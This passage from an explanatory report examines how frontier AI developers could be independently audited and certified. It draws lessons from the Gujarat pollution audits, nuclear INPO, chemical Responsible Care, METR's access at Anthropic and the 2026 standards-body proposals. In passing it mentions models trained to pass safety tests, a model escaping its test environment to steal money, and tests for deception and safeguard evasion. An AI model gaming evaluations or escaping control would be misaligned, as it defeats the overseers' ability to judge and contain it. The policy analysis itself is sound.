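| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat checks. The new rules reduced false passes across all pollutants by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported fewer passes at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

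About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities for a reading slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

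The evidence on false reports is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Part of the fall in pollution comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

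The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the first three began together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the incentive helped. But the researchers didn't randomize when it began, so something else could have contributed. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

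### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the governance body could choose the assessor and set the fee, so that assessors wouldn't lose income for being strict.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms with similar skills. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and each needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI body could assign an assessor to each developer for three years and then rotate them, without assigning any assessor to a company it has ties to.

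A second laboratory can check some assessments by rerunning the tests. In one respect this is easier for AI than for a factory, whose emissions vary from day to day, because a developer can preserve the exact model that the first assessor tested. The second laboratory also needs to know how the first ran the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results.

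Checking a random 20% of reports would not be enough. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false reports is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 89% for ten false reports but only 36% for two. An assessor of frontier models might write only a few reports a year, so the body should repeat part of every assessment.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their findings with, and many of the most important questions about AI safety don't have one. A second wastewater sample can show that an auditor's reading was wrong, but no similar test exists for an assessor's judgment that a company's safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. Even years without an attack wouldn't prove that judgment right.

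The reform also relied on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Independent payment and repeat checks would make reports about AI companies more honest, but the companies would have less reason to respond if nobody could penalize them for a bad report.

### Licensing private regulators

Some proposals would license private organizations to write safety rules as well as check compliance with them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the market would have to choose a regulator but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency.

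Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts this idea into a voluntary scheme:

1. A legislature creates a commission that includes the heads of technical agencies and appointees from outside government.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
3. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards.
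4. A developer that opts in chooses a body, which certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
5. The certified developer gains protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over other people's misuse of its models.
6. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection for non-compliance, and the commission can revoke the license of a private body that neglects its work.

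If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim couldn't sue the company for failing to prevent the theft unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection wouldn't apply if the model escaped from the company's test environment and stole the money itself. It also wouldn't cover claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

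Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with other technologies that people use for almost everything. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just for carrying the fraudster's call, for example. Without a statute, Ball argues, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real AI safety rules, one unusual case at a time. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

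These are fair criticisms of lawsuits, but the phone comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone line carries a fraudster's words, while an AI model can write them or supply technical skills that the criminal lacks. The scheme would also leave some victims of ordinary carelessness without compensation. Ball suggests alternatives, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The presumption is better for the public because a victim could still win by showing what the certifier missed, although Ball expects that some companies wouldn't join if the protection were weaker.

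California Senate Bill 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defense in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters of this approach often call the private bodies independent verification organizations.

### Would competing certifiers lower their standards?

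If developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the most lenient one, and stricter certifiers may have to relax their standards to stay in business. The old system in Gujarat is good evidence for this worry, and credit ratings provide more. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

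Competition can reward honesty. In a separate study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Ball expects something similar in AI, because a company that wants to automate a bank's work needs the bank to trust it. But a bank can't easily tell a strict certifier from a lenient one until something goes wrong.

Ball's main answer is that revoking a certifier's license would remove the liability protection of every developer it had certified. If a lax certifier overlooked a serious danger at one company, its other clients would lose their protection too, so developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation.

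Whether that works depends on how likely revocation is. To use invented numbers, suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delays, and losing protection would cost the developer $200 million. The lenient certifier is cheaper unless its annual chance of losing its license is at least ten percentage points higher than a strict certifier's. A commission that waited for a disaster before acting would probably revoke licenses too rarely to create that difference.

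Revocation is also hard to use on a large certifier. If three leading developers chose the same certifier, revoking its license would remove protection from most of the industry at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The commission might hesitate for the same reason governments hesitate to let a large bank fail. Ball acknowledges that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

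The threat would be more credible if the commission could also impose smaller penalties, such as fining a certifier or barring it from taking new clients. It could repeat some of each certifier's tests instead of waiting for an accident. It could also assign certifiers to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. That would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but also most of the competition that Ball hopes will produce better and cheaper methods. As a compromise, certifiers could compete on method while the commission sets a minimum standard for all of them, but the commission would then need more authority to make rules than Ball wants.

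### The Appia Foundation and Singapore's testers

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on June 17 to write detailed specifications for assessing AI. International standards often state requirements in general terms, and Appia plans to turn those requirements into criteria an assessor can check. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and large users of AI such as Mastercard and Siemens.

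Appia wants companies to be able to reuse evidence of compliance. A hospital's scheduling assistant, for example, might combine a model from one company, software from another and the hospital's own patient records. If the model developer has shown that the model meets the relevant specification, the software company can pass that evidence on to the hospital and assess only what it added. This would save a small software company from testing a frontier model that it didn't build and can't fully inspect.

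The evidence holds only for the conditions of the original test. If the software company retrains the model on new data or connects it to the hospital's email, the model may behave differently, and someone needs to decide which tests to repeat. Reusing evidence also spreads mistakes, since a faulty assessment of one popular model would become part of the evidence for thousands of products. Each certificate should therefore name the exact version and uses it covers, and if a certificate turns out to be wrong, the assessor should have to notify everyone who relies on it.

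Appia's members also include Nemko, which sells testing and certification, and Armilla AI, whose chief executive expects shared criteria to make AI risks easier to insure. These companies know which criteria an assessor can apply in practice, but a company that sells assessments can benefit from specifications that require more assessments.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, planned to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. The programme would publish a list of private testing firms with the technical skill to assess AI systems in areas such as healthcare, finance and hiring, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). It builds on a trial that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025.

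This kind of accreditation helps a hospital or bank that can't judge a tester's skills. It does less to reduce the conflict of interest, because a company can still choose the most lenient firm on the list. The auditors in Gujarat also had government certificates. Singapore could address the conflict by having the foundation repeat a sample of each tester's work and publish how often the results agree.

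### What METR could see at Anthropic

An independent and skilled assessor still needs access to the company's information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that evaluators shouldn't own its stock or depend on it financially.

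Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports but could require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. It compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR needs Anthropic's agreement.

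METR published its first major findings under close access in November. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not have surprised them.

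Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as the report discloses at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its announcement allowed redactions only in narrow categories, but the terms METR described let the company redact any non-public information. METR had begun the work in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

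That concern is reasonable, and not only commercially, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make competitors' models dangerous sooner. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

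Trust matters more here than it did in Gujarat because the evidence was open to several interpretations. Using Anthropic's version of a combined index of AI test scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the factor was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A second team could honestly reach a different answer from the same data, but outsiders can't compare their own answer with METR's without the redacted evidence.

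METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic expanded METR's access after the May criticism, which is encouraging, though a company under more financial pressure might respond differently.

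A government agency or a second evaluator could reduce the need to trust one organization by reading the full evidence in confidence and stating publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusions. If a company were unwilling to share the evidence, the agency or evaluator would need a legal right of access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them which documents to ask for and which results look suspicious. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

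The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

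The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if they shared them with a trusted evaluator. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may say nothing to be safe, and the evaluator would never find out what it had missed.

A certification scheme could require that, before an assessment starts, each developer and its assessor agree on what employees may share and through which channel. Employees who used that channel would be protected from dismissal for using it. If the company believed an employee had gone beyond the agreement, the government supervisor could examine the messages before the company imposed a penalty.

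## Evidence on whether industry bodies make industries safer

Honest audits matter only if they lead companies to do less harm, and few studies have tested whether industry bodies achieve that. FINRA's case counts, for example, measure how often it punishes brokers, not whether investors lose less money. The effect on safety is hard to test because disasters are rare and companies don't join industry bodies at random. The most useful evidence comes from the American nuclear power and chemical industries, which each organized themselves after a disaster.

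### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the US commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

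INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. They also watch the plant's operators respond to simulated problems. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want managers to think that safety means ticking boxes.

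INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but once a year its president shows them all to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it there. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more open with inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a plant deserved its grade.

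The grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage and lost power at their plants. NEIL can see INPO's grades and charges less to insure highly rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from another source, and none had ever tried.

Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, may be better than other insurers at getting an industry to cooperate on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees a sign of this in the Three Mile Island accident. Plant operators already had liability insurance before the accident, from American Nuclear Insurers, which belongs to ordinary insurance companies. One accident is weak evidence, however, because nobody knows how many others that insurer's inspections had prevented.

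The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that does its own inspections and can shut a plant down, backs up INPO and NEIL. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

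### What improved after Three Mile Island

US nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following decades. The early figures below come from the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, except the higher count of shutdowns, which comes from PNNL, a government laboratory. The later figures come from the magazine Nuclear News, Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance* and GlobeNewswire's *US Nuclear Energy Facilities Achieved Strong Safety Performance in 2012* (2013).

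| Indicator | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 63% in the early 1980s | 91.2% in 2017–2019 |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant each year | 6 to 7.3 in the early 1980s | 0 at the median plant in 2005 |
| Output lost to equipment failures, human error and similar problems | Over 5% in the mid-1990s | Under 2% every year from 2001 to 2012 |

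Most of the fall in shutdowns came early. Industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) show a drop of almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. The regulator put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident also changed many other things at once. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 that it had affected nearly every part of plant safety, including training, maintenance and government regulation. Owners had commercial reasons to improve too, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut and, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, credit rating agencies consider its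 capacity factor. Several troubled plants also closed in the 1990s, which raised the average without making any other plant safer.

These indicators also measure reliability more directly than meltdown risk. In 1989 INPO's president warned the NRC that too much emphasis on numbers such as unplanned shutdowns could lead to unsafe practices. An operator worried about the statistics might keep a reactor running when it should stop. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, despite years of inspections by INPO and the NRC.

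No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. About 100 reactors have run for 45 years, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years. If meltdowns happened on average once every 1,500 reactor-years, or once every 15 years across the country, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

INPO probably helped make nuclear plants safer, because it gave executives detailed comparisons with their peers and a strong reason to act on them. But how much it helped is unknown. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

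### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

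The program had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel companies that ignored the program, but a decade later it had not expelled any for that reason.

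King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using federally required emissions reports. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned roughly a third of the plants.

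King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because some are far more dangerous than others. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that a company must report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared each plant's emissions with that estimate.

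Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, members improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year at the company level. The difference was not statistically significant in a model that controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but this was a weak test because its estimate relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990.

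The timing of improvements is also evidence against the program. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of campaigners and neighbors to companies outside it.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Someone looking only at members would have seen large improvements and might have credited Responsible Care. This is a good reason to be careful with the nuclear figures. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that public pressure and more efficient production were the main causes of the decline. The study is also limited because it measured routine pollution, not accidents like Bhopal, and its models explained only a small part of the variation in companies'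 progress.

### What happened when outsiders began checking

The association replaced its codes with a modernized management system, and from 2005 it required members to get outside certification. Critics had asked for this kind of reform. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King listed third-party checks among the features of more successful programs. King also said a federal report credited the earlier research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

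Later studies found little sign that certification reduced pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed after the certification requirement began, and found no statistically detectable effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

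Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, which are too rare to give precise results. Other economists had found fewer accidents at members' plants before certification, so the evidence is more mixed on accidents than on pollution. Still, outside checks didn't produce the clear improvement that reformers expected. One likely reason is that certifiers of management systems check whether a company has suitable procedures, not whether its emissions have fallen. Another is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

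The American Chemistry Council's own figures don't show whether membership makes companies safer, because they don't compare members with non-members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) showed members' hazardous air pollutants up 2% since 2017, but 14% more plants were reporting. The 2025 edition showed these pollutants down 6% since 2017.

### What separates the two industries

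Five conditions could explain why INPO looks more successful than Responsible Care:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Yes, as Bhopal showed |
| Someone other than the company measures its safety | INPO inspects and grades every site | Members assessed themselves |
| The body can punish | Bad grades bring higher premiums and pressure from other executives | It could expel members but hadn't done so |
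| A regulator stands behind the body | The NRC learns of serious problems and can close a plant | Regulators limited pollution but didn't enforce the program's codes |
| Members don't compete on the hazard | Mostly true, since utilities served separate regions | Untrue, since a company could save money by controlling less pollution |

Both industries met the first condition, fear of a shared bad reputation, so that fear may explain why companies create these bodies but not why some work better than others. Nash, a researcher on industry codes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. Such an industry can improve its reputation through public relations as well as by becoming safer.

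A comparison of two industries can't establish which of the other four conditions matters most, because all four differed at once. INPO also had far fewer members, which makes cooperation easier, and the chemical studies had a control group while the nuclear figures did not. The evidence therefore supports a negative rule better than a positive one: joining a voluntary program with no independent checks or penalties is not good evidence that a company is safer.

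Other failures fit that rule. The oil spill commission describes a Securities and Exchange Commission program that let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. That same year, a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Power companies had opposed regulation of this waste and then promised to manage it under a voluntary plan. But the oil spill commission chose these examples to make its case, so they don't show how often voluntary programs fail.

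The commission also considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. It recommended a similar safety institute, separate from the industry's lobbying group, but warned against copying every detail. Unlike nuclear plants, which stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, oil companies keep moving to new sites, introduce new technology and guard their secrets from one another. Frontier AI is much more like oil drilling than nuclear power in these respects.

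### Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

One AI company's trouble can already affect its rivals. In June 2026, OpenAI was asked to limit its own release after the government restricted Anthropic. But most of those limits were brief, and customers could switch to another developer in the meantime. Trout argues that an AI catastrophe would do lasting damage to the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, and might deprive the public of AI's benefits for a generation, though no AI accident has yet tested this.

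A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI companies that depended on each other's reputations might likewise prefer to keep a dangerous flaw secret.

Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor shuts down automatically when certain readings go wrong, and inspectors can count how often that happens. AI researchers have the advantage of being able to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities on the same model, but nobody has an established measure of how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster. Even on the easier question of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, METR could give only a wide range. Developers might also train their models to do well on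 any measure that a safety body adopted.

Outsiders can still find specific weaknesses, as Amazon's researchers did in Anthropic's models before the June shutdown. Inspectors on loan from rival companies would probably find more, especially if they could examine models before release.

The AI industry has no body that could punish a company for what such inspectors found. Trout wrote in December 2025 that the Frontier Model Forum might be an early version of one but had a very long way to go before it resembled INPO. The Forum doesn't grade its members. It has one advantage over the chemical industry's association: a handful of chief executives can easily meet in one room. Such a meeting would put much less pressure on developers who weren't there, including those in China.

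The events of June showed that government power is more common than a regulator with clear rules. INPO could report a failing plant to the NRC knowing roughly what the agency required and what it might do next. An AI body would lack that knowledge while the administration's testing framework remains unpublished. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough without government enforcement.

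A regulator's support can also weaken. The NRC is revising its inspection program, partly in response to an executive order requiring it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". INPO has not yet shown how well it would work under a less demanding agency.

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the condition on competition. A utility in Illinois lost no customers when one in Pennsylvania made its reactor safer, and a plant with fewer breakdowns sold more electricity. AI developers compete to release more capable models sooner, and some capabilities customers want, such as finding flaws in software, can also be dangerous. This rivalry also affects oversight, as it was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's evidence.

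Some competition does favor safety. Trout thinks customers can judge the everyday reliability of many AI products fairly well, which gives companies a reason to fix frequent mistakes. Competition does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers can't observe the risk when they choose a product and the harm falls mostly on other people.

### Could an insurer do INPO's job for AI?

Trout proposes using insurance to supply several of the missing conditions. Insurance can make companies less careful because the insurer pays for their mistakes (moral hazard). It makes an industry safer only if the insurer's inspections, prices and policy terms more than offset this effect. Trout expects that to happen most often with catastrophic risks. Companies tend to ignore these risks, and insurers can't safely wait for claims to learn about them.

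A badly designed insurance law would do little to make AI safer. Trout expects that insurers would make little effort to prevent catastrophes if the law required many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have little reason to be strict with their own parent companies.

Trout would instead require only a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it didn't own outright. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10% of that amount each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects ordinary insurers would refuse to offer that much.

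The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Its members would also have good reason to watch one another, because if six developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim caused by one would cost each about $333 million.

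The plan has weaknesses that NEIL doesn't. NEIL spreads its risk across about 100 reactors, whereas an AI mutual would have only a few members, and the same technical flaw might affect several of them. NEIL pays for damage to its members' own property, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, whose losses could far exceed $2 billion. The mutual would have no financial reason to prevent losses above its coverage limit.

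An insurer can also save money by helping a client avoid blame. Trout cites research finding that lawyers hired for cyber insurance clients buried damaging information about security failures. Trout proposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. This reduces the benefit of hiding evidence, although victims would still have to show that the company's model caused the harm.

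Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but didn't fund the research. The paper acknowledges that risks nobody has measured are hard to price, but argues that an insurer could still base premiums on simple facts, such as how widely a company's models are used, and refuse to cover a company that lacked basic protections.

Refusing to insure a developer would probably matter more than adjusting its premium. A hypothetical developer that earned $500 million a month from a new model would not delay its release by a month for a $30 million discount. But if the law required insurance, a developer without it couldn't release the model. The mutual would then have a power close to licensing, and the companies it insured would elect its board, so it would need independent governors and a government supervisor, as an SRO would.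 It would also need inspectors. INPO was already inspecting plants before its grades affected NEIL's premiums, but no organization yet has the access and staff to inspect every frontier developer.

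## The 2026 proposals for a frontier AI standards body

Several plans from 2026 would supply the inspectors an AI insurer would need. Google, OpenAI, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the legal researcher Mark Thomas each proposed a way for outsiders to examine frontier models, and the US Treasury reportedly helped draft another plan. Most of the plans borrow from FINRA. The plans differ most on whether anyone but the developer could keep a dangerous model off the market.

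### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, would give the evaluator the least power. It builds on CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it, and its director would report to a cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings along with its response.

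If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. In a hypothetical case, an evaluation takes one team 30 days, the deadline is 45 days and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams will finish two evaluations by day 30 and no more until day 60, so three models could be released without a completed evaluation.

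OpenAI has good reason to want a deadline, since an understaffed or hostile agency could otherwise delay a model indefinitely. But the law could let CAISI extend the deadline once for a model that had already shown dangerous abilities in testing.

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a new supervised self-regulatory organization, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). It would have industry funding, market-rate salaries, staff with security clearances, and a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google's list of precedents includes FINRA and NERC, which fit well, and the American Medical Association, which doesn't, because doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

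At first, each developer under FARO would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor to check once a year that it had followed the framework, and attest to this before releasing a materially new model. Auditors would examine the models themselves only after FARO had adopted technical standards. Until then, a company could write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass, much as chemical companies could under Responsible Care. Google expects FARO to enforce binding rules but doesn't say what would happen to a model whose developer failed an audit.

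In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test AI models for cyberattack skills, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers couldn't see in advance, so that they couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

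Days after that essay, according to Thomas, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. In late July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. Little else about it is public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the final say. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Outside testers would check models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The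 testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed extending these controls from releases to training. Its outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and a way to pace the whole frontier, with government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

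The speed limit would matter most if AI made research much faster. Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build the next, so that four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, a total of 225. A 90-day wait after each of the first three would raise the total to 495 days. Parekh (2026), in a commentator's newsletter called *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Three waits of that length would add only 42 days. The real delays would be shorter because a company could keep working with its older models during each wait.

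The table compares the six plans. Thomas's dates from April and July, and the Amodei row draws on the June and November essays.

| Plan | Who is covered | Who sits on the board | Who pays | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Developers of frontier models, using 10²⁶ operations as a first threshold | Independent directors and industry representatives | Industry | Outside auditors, who check procedures first and models later | Not spelled out | Agreements with other countries to accept each other's checks |
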